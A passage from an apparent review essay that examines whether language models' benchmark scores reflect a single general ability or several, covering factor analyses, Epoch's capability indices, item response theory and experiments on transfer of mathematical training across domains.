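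Difficulty may be a simpler explanation. GSM8K is much easier than MATH, and easy and hard tests can separate in this kind of analysis even if they measure the same ability, because strong models get similar scores on easy tests and weak models get similar scores on hard ones. The pairing of MATH with GPQA was also unstable, with a correlation of 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.13 among those from the following six months.

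Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, but this is not evidence that models trade one ability for another. Krakauer attaches some weight to it, though arithmetic alone produces a figure like that. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it leaves five remainders that add up to almost zero for every model. If one is above zero, the others must on average be below it. If the remainders also have equal variance, their average correlation must be about −1/4, whatever the benchmarks measure.

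He also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. The downward trend is plausible, but four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and usually much more.

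### How many abilities can look like one

A large first factor shows that scores on the benchmarks are correlated. Krakauer distinguishes this from the claim that a single capacity causes the scores to rise together, which would need other evidence. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made the same objection to Spearman in 1916.

Suppose there are ten unrelated skills, such as recalling definitions, handling fractions and noticing when a case is missing. Each skill varies equally across models, and each benchmark score is the sum of eight of them. Any two benchmarks then share at least six of the ten skills. Their correlation is the number of shared skills divided by eight, so it is at least 0.75. A factor analysis of these benchmarks would find a large general factor, although the example includes no general ability. Training that improved one skill would leave the other nine unchanged.

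Scores on different benchmarks also rise and fall together because many models learn from overlapping text and developers work on all the benchmarks they know their customers look at. Developers with larger budgets can spend more on every area.

Kearns examined how much model size contributes to the correlations between benchmarks, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of short reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, with individual pairs ranging from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but a model that does better than others of its size on one subtask still tends to do better on the rest.

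A conventional factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and a second with 16%. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor mostly reflected the size of the language models. He built an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which size influences several abilities and these influence scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The curve makes sense because scores can't rise above 100% or, on multiple-choice questions, fall much below guessing. With this method, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance, and Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier work is best explained as a proxy for size.

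The change of scale, rather than the addition of size, seems to have split the dominant factor. When he fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, the factor had already split, and the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did improve two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. But a general factor that splits when the analyst rescales the scores is a weak basis for claims about how many abilities language models have, whether one or three.

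Kearns's prediction test is more useful for guessing scores in one area from scores in another. He left out each subtask in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to predict the highest 20%. This worked better than predicting from size alone on all 19 subtasks, but by very different margins. The squared error was 93% lower for questions about a table of penguins, but only 16% lower for counting objects in a list. Even with a strong overall correlation, then, some tasks are much easier to predict from the rest than others. Kearns's model also had a lower average error than predictions based on principal components, but that difference could easily be due to chance. None of the 19 subtasks is a branch of mathematics, and the one arithmetic subtask in the original set was dropped because some models had no results for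 it.

### What remains after general capability

With a more varied set of tests, the general component is smaller and a second one can appear. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from shortly after the release of Google's Gemini 3, uses the 39 benchmarks in Epoch's index of general capability. It includes only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were still missing, so the analysis fills each gap with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores, which may make the patterns look tidier than they are.

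The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were no larger than noise. The squared weights of the benchmarks below make up just over 80% of the second component's total.

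| Benchmark | Main content | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

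The author first interpreted a high value on this component as meaning that a model was good at tasks it carries out on its own, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague recognised this at once as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

Mathematics contributes little to this "Claudiness". FrontierMath Tier 4 is the only mathematics test in the table, and its squared weight is 7% of the total. Epoch's easier FrontierMath problems and its mock AIME had prominent weights in the first component but are not listed for the second. Any connection between the second component and mathematics may be limited to very hard problems.

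The author uses it to compare two explanations of the general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all the abilities and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

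AI has had examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to continue text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. The author counts Claudiness as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. If coding ability carried over fully to mathematics, Anthropic's focus on coding and on tasks where the model acts on its own should have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics too, but it did not.

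The author doesn't consider this strong evidence, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger. Even that spending is ambiguous, since developers could be buying specialised data and also getting good transfer from it. A better test would be whether general capability still predicted scores on a benchmark of something very unusual. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

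If the contingent explanation is largely right, models' performance in a branch of mathematics would keep pace with their performance in other branches as long as developers kept investing in it. Performance in a neglected branch could fall behind without any change in the models' algebra scores.

### An index for mathematics

Epoch's index of general capability offers another way to look for uneven profiles. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method to compare models that had taken different tests. It resembles item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single problems. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

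1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that depends on how varied the benchmark's problems are. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.1 per point, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 10 points below it 27%. A program chooses all the values together so that the predictions come as close as possible to the known scores.

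The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A single number for each model explained an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken.

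Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts benchmark results on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a mathematics version, which keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall performs on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160, and less well on other benchmarks. To receive a mathematics index, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two mathematics benchmarks, so the index can be based on very few tests.

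These numbers measure a model relative to other models. If every developer's models became much better at mathematics and no better at coding, the mathematics benchmarks would be given lower estimated difficulties, so Epoch warns against using the indices to compare long-term progress in mathematics and software. A high mathematics index also doesn't mean that a model is better at mathematics than at coding in absolute terms.

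Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude models had generally been weaker in mathematics and stronger in software than their general index scores would suggest. This fits the earlier finding about Claudiness but doesn't independently confirm it, because both use Epoch's collection of scores. The lead in software persisted in recent models, but the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than about a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A weakness in one generation of a developer's models therefore doesn't reliably predict the same weakness in the next.

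OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, scored higher in mathematics than in software. In September 2026 it had 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. Such reversals are to be expected between models only two points apart overall.

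The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores is modest, equal to roughly five months of progress by the leading models at the rate Ho and colleagues measured in 2025. A buyer who chose Astra for its mathematics would have got a model only slightly behind the best in software.

A rank near the top does not guarantee a particular level of performance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest general index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

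### Why mixed tests can hide differences between branches

Most of these studies compare mathematics with coding or science. When they include two mathematics tests, these usually differ more in difficulty than in subject, and each covers several branches. Averaging over branches can make scores on two tests correlate much more strongly than scores on the individual branches do.

In the earlier example, leading models' scores in any two branches have a correlation of only 0.2. If two benchmarks each contained equal numbers of algebra, geometry, analysis and topology problems, a model's score on either one would be its average over the same four branches, so the two benchmarks would have a correlation of 1 apart from sampling error. A researcher who saw only the benchmark totals could not tell that models' algebra scores barely predict their topology scores.

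Real branches are probably more closely related than that, but not always as closely as one might expect from the benchmark studies. Among the 13 open models that Kuang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between hard algebra and hard topology was 0.54. Epoch's median correlation between entirely different categories, such as mathematics and coding, was 0.68. The two figures come from different groups of models, and Epoch's covers a much wider range of release dates, so they don't show that topology is less closely related to algebra than coding is. But given the lower figure, it isn't safe to assume that the correlation between two branches of mathematics is at least 0.68.

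## Predicting answers to individual problems from an ability profile

Item response theory uses a language model's answers to individual problems instead of its benchmark totals. It separates the model's ability from the problems' difficulty, and it can estimate whether a particular model will solve a particular problem.

### One ability and one difficulty

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model a single ability θ and each problem a single difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

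1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

This is the S-curve from Epoch's capability index, with a slope of 1 and single problems instead of whole benchmarks. A program again estimates all the values together, this time from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

An invented example has two language models and two problems.

| | Algebra problem (difficulty 0) | Topology problem (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 73% | 27% |
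| Model with ability 0 | 50% | 12% |

Both models do much worse on the topology problem only because it is harder. The first model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are 2.7 times the second's on both problems, because each problem's difficulty cancels out of the ratio. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses the same cancellation to compare a model's answers to one question in several languages.

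If this formula held for all of mathematics, an algebra test would be enough to rank models in topology, and also to predict their topology scores once the difficulty of the topology problems had been measured. Two models could swap places between domains only by luck. Kuang and colleagues found that o1 beat R1 in hard algebra but lost to it by a wide margin in hard topology, on test sets large enough to rule out luck. A formula with a single ability for each model cannot produce that reversal, however difficult the problems in each domain are, although a quirk in how the program scored o1's answers might explain it.

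A common extension gives each problem a slope, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Slopes change how far apart two models' chances of solving a problem are, but the model with higher ability still has the better chance.

### Several abilities

To allow for reversals, researchers can give each language model several abilities and record in a table which ones each problem needs. In the invented table below, 1 means that the problem needs the ability. The last column is for a model with an ability of 2 in algebra, −1 in geometry and 0 in counting. Each entry in that column comes from adding the model's values for the abilities the problem needs and substituting the sum for θ, with every difficulty set to 0.

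| Problem | Algebra | Geometry | Counting | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a cubic equation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Find where a line meets a circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Count the ways to paint a cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

With a single ability, a language model would have the same chance of solving each of three equally difficult problems. With an ability profile, the chance depends on which abilities the problem requires, so a model with the opposite strengths would find the cube easier than the equation. Because the abilities are added together, strong algebra can make up for weak geometry in the second problem. This is not always realistic, since some problems can't be solved without a particular theorem.

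Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, built a table of this kind with 35 mathematical abilities. They include 22 areas of knowledge, such as number theory, Euclidean geometry and graph theory, and 13 thinking skills, such as diagnosing errors. The list does not include topology. A language model proposed the abilities, and experts reviewed the whole list. A language model then marked which abilities each problem needs, and experts checked a random tenth of these markings.

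The team tested 41 language models, 35 of them open, on MATH-500 and on the mathematics questions in MMLU (748) and MMLU-Pro (1,351), which are multiple-choice tests covering many subjects. A small neural network combines the abilities, rather than simply adding them, and is constrained so that raising an ability can never lower the predicted chance of success.

### How stable the 35 abilities are

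If the abilities are real, a language model that ranks high in polynomials on one benchmark should also rank high in polynomials on another. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the 19 abilities that were required by more than ten problems in every benchmark. The median rank correlation between estimates of the same ability from two benchmarks was 0.66, and for 14 of the 19 abilities the correlation was above 0.5 in all three pairs of benchmarks.

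Sampling error lowers these correlations, so 0.66 is respectable, but it doesn't show that the abilities are distinct. If the models differed only in overall strength, all 35 estimates would reflect that strength, and each would still correlate across benchmarks. The abilities would look distinct if estimates for polynomials on one benchmark correlated more strongly with those for polynomials on another than with those for geometry, but the published figures only pair each ability with itself.

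Abilities with fewer than ten problems in a benchmark had weak or non-significant correlations with the models' accuracy on those problems. The benchmarks cover the abilities very unevenly. Graph theory has three problems in MMLU, 12 in MMLU-Pro and none in MATH-500. Six of the 13 thinking skills have five or fewer problems across the three benchmarks combined, and two, constructing a procedure and executing one, have none. Some of the 2,599 mathematics problems almost certainly require carrying out a procedure, so the labels are a questionable guide to what the problems need.

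### How well the profile predicts unseen problems

Zhang and colleagues estimated the profiles from a random 90% of a benchmark's problems, predicted the answers to the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. They also estimated profiles on one benchmark and predicted the answers on another.

They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"). For each language model, every problem it solved is paired with every problem it failed. AUC is the share of pairs in which the method gave the solved problem the higher chance of being solved, with ties counting as half. If the model solved three problems and failed two, there are six pairs, and ranking five of them correctly gives an AUC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted chances are too high or too low overall. A method that gave 90% to every solved problem and 80% to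 every failed one would have an AUC of 1 even if the model had solved only a tenth of the problems.

Averaged over the ten repetitions, AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark, depending on the language model and the benchmark, and from 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. A profile estimated from one mathematics test therefore seems to predict answers on another test almost as well as on the same test.

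The AUCs are surprisingly high for weak models. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. It gets 40% right, half of them by luck. Even a perfect prediction of which answers it knows would have an AUC of only 0.75, because nothing distinguishes its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. Six of the 41 models have about a billion parameters or fewer and probably guess often, yet no model's AUC on the MMLU questions is below 0.81. The results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

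### Many abilities against one ability plus difficulty

Even if the figures are right, the profile may contribute nothing to them. Integral calculus problems might be hard for all 41 models and arithmetic problems easy for all of them. A method that had learned this would rank the problems well for every model, even if no model were relatively better at calculus than another. The test of a 35-ability profile is whether it predicts better than one overall ability combined with a good estimate of each problem's difficulty.

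The baselines in *Beyond Scores* can't show whether 35 abilities predict answers better than one. One baseline used each model's overall accuracy, and another used item response theory with a single ability. The paper had no difficulty estimates for the unseen problems, so it gave them all the same difficulty. Both baselines therefore predicted the same chance of a correct answer on every problem. Neither could rank one problem above another, so their AUC had to be exactly 0.500. The 35-ability method also used one difficulty for all the problems, but it could still distinguish them by their labels. A fairer baseline would have used one ability and an average difficulty for each combination of labels.

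*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) makes a comparison closer to the one needed. It compares two methods that make predictions from a new question's text. The baseline assumes a single ability and predicts the question's difficulty, while the paper's own method predicts how much the question draws on each of several abilities. The paper tests both on 11 collections of questions, one of them mathematical, and calculates AUC in two ways.

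The first way takes one question and checks whether the method gives higher chances to the language models that solved it than to those that failed. Several abilities consistently did better than one here, which means that different questions favour different models. The second takes one language model and checks whether the method separates the questions it solved from those it failed, as Zhang and colleagues did. Here the method with several abilities was competitive in most collections but not consistently better. So the profile helped more with choosing a model for a question than with foreseeing which questions a given model would fail. (Shang and colleagues report the AUC at the 90th percentile of questions or models, so typical values are lower.)

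A study with a very large sample can detect a second ability that hardly matters. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared one-ability and two-ability versions of a statistical model on MMLU's 14,042 questions. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. The two-ability version still predicted about 700,000 held-out answers better, by far more than chance would explain. But the total gain was 243.6 on a logarithmic scale, so the two-ability version gave the answers that occurred only about 0.03% more probability on average, which is too little to matter to someone choosing a language model.

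### Six structures fitted to the same answers

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of arranging abilities. It used answers to six benchmarks from over 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Only one benchmark, the hardest level of MATH, is purely mathematical. The others test general knowledge, science, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning.

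The team fitted six structures to 400 random samples of problems. In the bifactor structure, every answer depends on a general ability and one specific to the benchmark, and all these abilities are unrelated to each other. The table gives each structure's AUC on held-out answers and its comparative fit index, which measures how well it reproduces the correlations between problems. An index of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

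| Structure | AUC on held-out answers | Fit to correlations |
|---|---|---|
| General ability plus unrelated specific ones (bifactor) | 0.954 | 0.843 |
| One unrelated ability per benchmark | 0.953 | 0.344 |
| General ability acting through benchmark abilities | 0.938 | 0.803 |
| One ability | 0.915 | 0.760 |
| General ability plus correlated specific ones | 0.771 | 0.886 |
| One ability per benchmark, correlated | 0.731 | 0.804 |

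The bifactor structure predicted best, but its AUC was only 0.04 higher than that of a single ability and 0.001 higher than that of unrelated abilities. The second difference is far smaller than the margin of error. A single ability therefore predicts nearly as well, even across tests as different as mathematics and following instructions. These AUCs aren't comparable with those in *Beyond Scores*, because the structures fitted here included estimates of each problem's difficulty.

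The structure with unrelated abilities predicts held-out answers well because it estimates each ability from a model's answers on the same benchmark. It never has to use one benchmark to predict another, so it doesn't help the topologist with only an algebra score. It also fits the correlations between benchmarks very badly, because it assumes there are none. The two structures with correlated abilities reproduce the correlations fairly well, and one of them does so better than any other structure, but both predict held-out answers poorly, which suggests that they fit noise in the data.

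Some of the bifactor structure's advantage also comes from its flexibility. Hardy and colleagues shuffled the problems between benchmarks, which made the groups meaningless, and fitted the structures again. The bifactor's fit index fell only from 0.843 to about 0.797, still above the 0.760 for a single ability, so nearly half of its advantage on this measure remained.

The estimates of mathematics-specific ability had a reliability of 0.62, where 1 means no measurement error, compared with 0.68 for instruction-following and below 0.3 for the other four benchmarks. Mathematics scores therefore seem to reflect something beyond general ability. This may partly be the format, since mathematics and instruction-following are the two tests on this leaderboard where models write their own answers instead of choosing from options. Because the structure includes only one ability for all of mathematics,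 it can't show whether algebra and geometry need separate abilities.

### Why the number of abilities keeps changing

Analyses of benchmark totals have variously found three factors, one factor and two components. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, argues that such disagreements arise mostly because the analyses included different language models and tests. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it, so no factor appears for an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. The four leading models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 solved every contest problem in number theory, so an analysis of their scores could not find a number theory factor. An analysis of weaker models' scores on the same problems might have found one.

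A narrow set of tests has a similar effect, because an ability that no test requires can't appear either. The argument also applies to general factors, because a study that finds one has described particular models on particular tests, and the next generation of models may differ in other ways. The result also depends on the method. Kearns found that changing the scale split his dominant factor.

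The team's alternative, ADeLe, defines the abilities in advance. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces 18 scales for what a problem demands, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the formal sciences. GPT-4o rated 16,108 problems from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A language model's ability on a scale is the level at which it solves half the problems that demand no higher level on any other scale. This level depends only on that model's answers, so adding new models to the study doesn't change it.

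The ratings also give an estimate of a problem's difficulty before any language model has attempted it, which the unseen problems in *Beyond Scores* lacked. One of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, solved 90.5% of GSM8K but only 13.3% of the harder half of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark. Its abilities on three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while a typical problem from the olympiad set has demands of around 4 or even 5. This difference in demands can explain the gap between the two scores without reference to branches of mathematics.

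Predictions based on the ratings were nearly as good on new tasks. Across the 15 language models, AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on tasks represented in the predictor's training data and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks that were not. The average fell from 0.82 to 0.80.

It is less clear that these 18 abilities are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues report that none of the alternative lists they tried came close to theirs. But in its later case for adopting ADeLe, the team says the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers build predictive models on it. If several lists predict about equally well, researchers can't tell from good predictions which abilities a language model has. ADeLe also puts mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science on one knowledge scale, so it can't represent a model that knows algebra but not topology.

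### Problems nobody has tested and domains nobody has tested

Most of these results come from problems that no longer challenge the best models. The leaderboard data end in March 2025, and the models in the ADeLe study date from early 2025 or earlier. On MATH-500, GPT-5 failed only three problems. A random tenth of the benchmark would include none of those three about 73% of the time, and AUC can't be calculated without at least one failure. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report a MATH-500 figure with a modest spread for all 41 models, including the newer GPT-5.1, which is hard to explain if GPT-5.1 did about as well as GPT-5.

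Harder problems would fix that, but they wouldn't fix how these studies choose their test problems. When Zhang and colleagues set aside a random tenth of a benchmark, the other 90% still contains algebra, geometry and most of the other subjects. Their tests across benchmarks also mostly involve subjects that appear in both benchmarks. Predicting the answer to a new geometry problem from a profile that already includes a geometry estimate is much easier than predicting geometry answers from algebra. To test the harder prediction, they would have to remove every geometry problem, estimate the profiles, and then predict the geometry answers. Kearns did something similar with reasoning puzzles, and his success varied greatly from one puzzle to another.

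Shang and colleagues also trained their method on one collection of questions and tested it on another. The method could still partly predict which language models would solve a given question, but its predictions of which questions a given model would solve were often close to guessing. This fits the difference between ranking and level, although their collections differ far more than two branches of mathematics do.

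The bifactor structure can be used to calculate how uncertain a prediction is when a language model has not been tested in an area. Suppose that a model's general ability gives it a 73% chance of solving a typical topology problem, and that topology-specific ability has a standard deviation of one point across models. If the model has never attempted a topology problem, the best guess is that its specific ability is average. The 95% range for its true chance is then 28% to 95%, even if the difficulty of the problem is known exactly. If the model had attempted 20 such problems and solved about 73% of them, the range would narrow to roughly 53% to 87%.

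## Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others

A training experiment compares the same model before and after training in one domain, so it can show whether learning algebra helps with topology. Correlations across models can't show this, because the models differ in more than their algebra. If a model's topology score rises after algebra training by more than chance would explain, the training caused the rise, which is called positive transfer. A fall in the score is called negative transfer.

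If a model's topology score rises after training on algebra, the experiment doesn't show which part of the training raised it. A model trained on several thousand worked algebra problems also learns how to lay out a solution, how long to keep working and where to put the final answer. Any of these could raise the score even if the algebra itself didn't help. To isolate the effect of the algebra, researchers need a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training in another subject.

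The results may also not hold for the leading models. The experiments so far have used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Leading models are much larger, and their developers train them on many domains together, so they have no algebra-only stage whose effects could spread to other domains.

### Training on one field at a time

Kuang and colleagues, whose tests in four fields gave uneven results, also fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on each field. Alibaba had already trained this model heavily on mathematics. The training sets had between 6,512 and 8,330 problems. The team used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones fixed. They trained another copy only on filling in missing names and conditions in mathematical definitions.

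The table gives the percentage of problems each copy solved, with the easier set first and the harder set second.

| Trained on | Algebra | Analysis | Geometry | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 80.5 / 65.2 | 67.7 / 66.5 | 57.3 / 51.9 | 52.1 / 53.4 |
| Algebra | 80.2 / 69.7 | 75.8 / 71.5 | 65.7 / 57.5 | 56.0 / 62.3 |
| Analysis | 81.3 / 66.4 | 71.8 / 64.9 | 58.2 / 55.8 | 46.1 / 54.1 |
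| Geometry | 79.6 / 68.1 | 69.8 / 59.5 | 57.3 / 56.0 | 52.8 / 60.9 |
| Topology | 79.7 / 64.4 | 71.5 / 59.2 | 61.7 / 55.6 | 53.7 / 59.1 |
| Definitions | 81.3 / 66.1 | 69.7 / 72.3 | 62.3 / 59.8 | 55.6 / 57.2 |

In the main evaluation by Kuang and colleagues, which the table above uses, algebra training raised the two geometry scores by 8.4 and 5.6 points, and geometry training raised them by 0 and 4.1. Their paper incorrectly reports gains of 13.6 and about 4 points for algebra training, and 6.1 and 2.4 for geometry training. The team subtracted the original model's topology scores instead of its geometry scores, and took the second pair of figures from the copy trained on analysis instead of the one trained on geometry.

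The comparison between the two copies doesn't depend on the starting scores. The copy trained on algebra beat the one trained on geometry by 8.4 points on the easier geometry problems and by 1.5 points on the harder ones.

Most of the larger differences are too big to be due to chance. Each test set has over 1,000 problems, and if a model's results before and after training have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the change is about 3 points. Of the 32 changes after training on a single field, 18 are larger than that, and chance alone would produce only one or two. Repeating the training with different random seeds changed the scores by less than a point. The changes on the easier algebra problems, all between −0.9 and +0.8, could easily be noise.

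Some transfer was negative. Training on topology lowered the score on harder analysis problems by 7.3 points, and training on geometry lowered it by 7.0. Kuang and colleagues suggest that the training problems were too unlike the analysis problems. But training on analysis itself didn't raise that score either (it fell by 1.6 points, within the margin of error), so some of the decline may come from the fine-tuning rather than the subject. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Training only on easier analysis problems lowered the score on the harder ones by 4.3 points, while training only on the harder ones left it almost unchanged.

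### Whether the algebra made the difference

The copy trained on algebra scored highest of the four single-field copies on seven of the eight tests. In analysis, geometry and topology, it beat the copy trained on that field at both levels of difficulty. This could mean that algebra is useful everywhere, or that the algebra set was better training material. It was the largest of the four sets, and its solutions may have been clearer.

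The copy trained on definitions gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement has nothing to do with algebra. Its scores on the six tests outside algebra rose by 4.7 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the copy trained on algebra. Training without algebra problems therefore produced a gain about 70% as large. Definitions are relevant to every field, though, so this isn't a pure control.

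Another of the team's tests, in which models solve problems in formal mathematical language, supports the same conclusion. The original model scored 34.4%. It scored 53.7% after training on that kind of problem, 53.5% after training on definitions, and 50.3% after training on counterexamples. These three quite different exercises produced similar gains of 16 to 19 points, which suggests that the model mostly learned something they had in common, such as how to present an answer.

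When the team repeated the algebra and geometry training with a second model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, the results were inconclusive. No score changed by more than 2.8 points. According to the column headings, geometry training helped geometry more than algebra training did, the opposite of the Qwen result. But this model's geometry and analysis scores are swapped elsewhere in the paper. If the headings are wrong, algebra training helped geometry more, as it did with Qwen.

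### Harder versions of the same problem

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the training material much more tightly by writing 40 programs that generate problems in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. Each program fills a template with new numbers, computes the answer, and has a setting for difficulty, such as the size of a grid or the number of letters in a word.

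The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 easy problems at a time, with a program checking the answers. They then tested it on harder problems of the same kind, on problems that combine two skills, and on problems where the usual method works badly.

The gains on harder problems varied widely. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, the model solved about 30% before training. Training raised its score by 61 points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points at the next level up. In geometry, the model started below 15% and gained 31 points at the training levels but 8 at the next. For a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average gains were 51 points at the training levels and 24 at the next.

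Less than half of the average gain carried over to slightly harder versions of the same problem, and at higher levels of difficulty the gain could disappear. Training on the two easiest levels of a task about greatest common divisors raised the score on the third level from 6% to 10%, but with only 100 problems, that change could be due to chance. The model solved 3% of the fifth-level problems both before and after training on levels one to four.

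### Combining two skills

For the second test, Sun and colleagues trained the model separately on two skills, always from different domains, and then gave it problems that need both. One test problem was to find the greatest common divisor of the polynomials x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. In training, the model had practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961, and finding the real roots of polynomials (the real numbers that make them zero).

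Factorising the two polynomials gives

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4),

and the remaining factors have nothing in common, so the answer is x² + 1.

Using the two practised skills one after the other gives the wrong answer. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2. The common factor, x² + 1, has no real roots, so a model that compared the two lists would answer that the polynomials have no common factor. To get the problem right, it has to treat polynomials as having factors, much as whole numbers do. Training on the two skills did not improve the model's score on problems of this type.

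Scores on most of the other combined problems rose by 6 points or less, even though training raised the score on a task about rotating polygons, for example, from 13% to about 80%. Two sets of combined problems improved more, and Sun and colleagues investigated them by training the model on other pairs of skills and testing it on the same problems. One set combines matrix rank (the number of independent rows in a table of numbers) with probability. The other combines polygon rotation with letter patterns, and includes counting the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon can form.

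| Combined problems | Skills trained | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix rank and probability | Matrix rank, probability | 30 | 38 |
| | Matrix rank, letter patterns | 30 | 35 |
| | Common divisors, probability | 30 | 29 |
| | Common divisors, linear equations | 30 | 12 |
| Polygon rotation and letter patterns | Polygon rotation, letter patterns | 5 | 20 |
| | Polygon rotation, distributing letters | 5 | 10 |
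| | Basic geometry, letter patterns | 5 | 7 |
| | Common divisors, linear equations | 5 | 2 |

These comparisons have a control that the training on single fields lacked, because the method and amount of training are the same in every row. The differences in score therefore come from what the model was trained on. In both sets of problems, training on the relevant pair of skills raised the score most, and training on the unrelated pair lowered it. Training in algebra and arithmetic helped with everything in Kuang and colleagues' experiment, but not in this one.

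Each set of combined problems has only 20 to 50 questions, though. In a set of 20, the rise from 5% to 20% would be three more correct answers. The order of the rows is more convincing than any single gain because it is nearly the same in both sets.

### When the practised method is the wrong one

The third test gives the model problems that look like the ones in training but need a different approach. In training, the model found the rank of ordinary matrices, usually by subtracting multiples of rows from each other until only the independent ones remained. One test problem has a matrix of any size filled with 1s and 0s in a chequerboard pattern. Such a matrix has only two different rows, so its rank is 2 and no calculation is needed.

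After training, the model's score on ordinary matrix problems rose by 56 points, but its score on unusual ones fell from 70% to 40%. This is negative transfer within a single topic, and no one could have predicted it from the higher score on ordinary problems. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few test problems.

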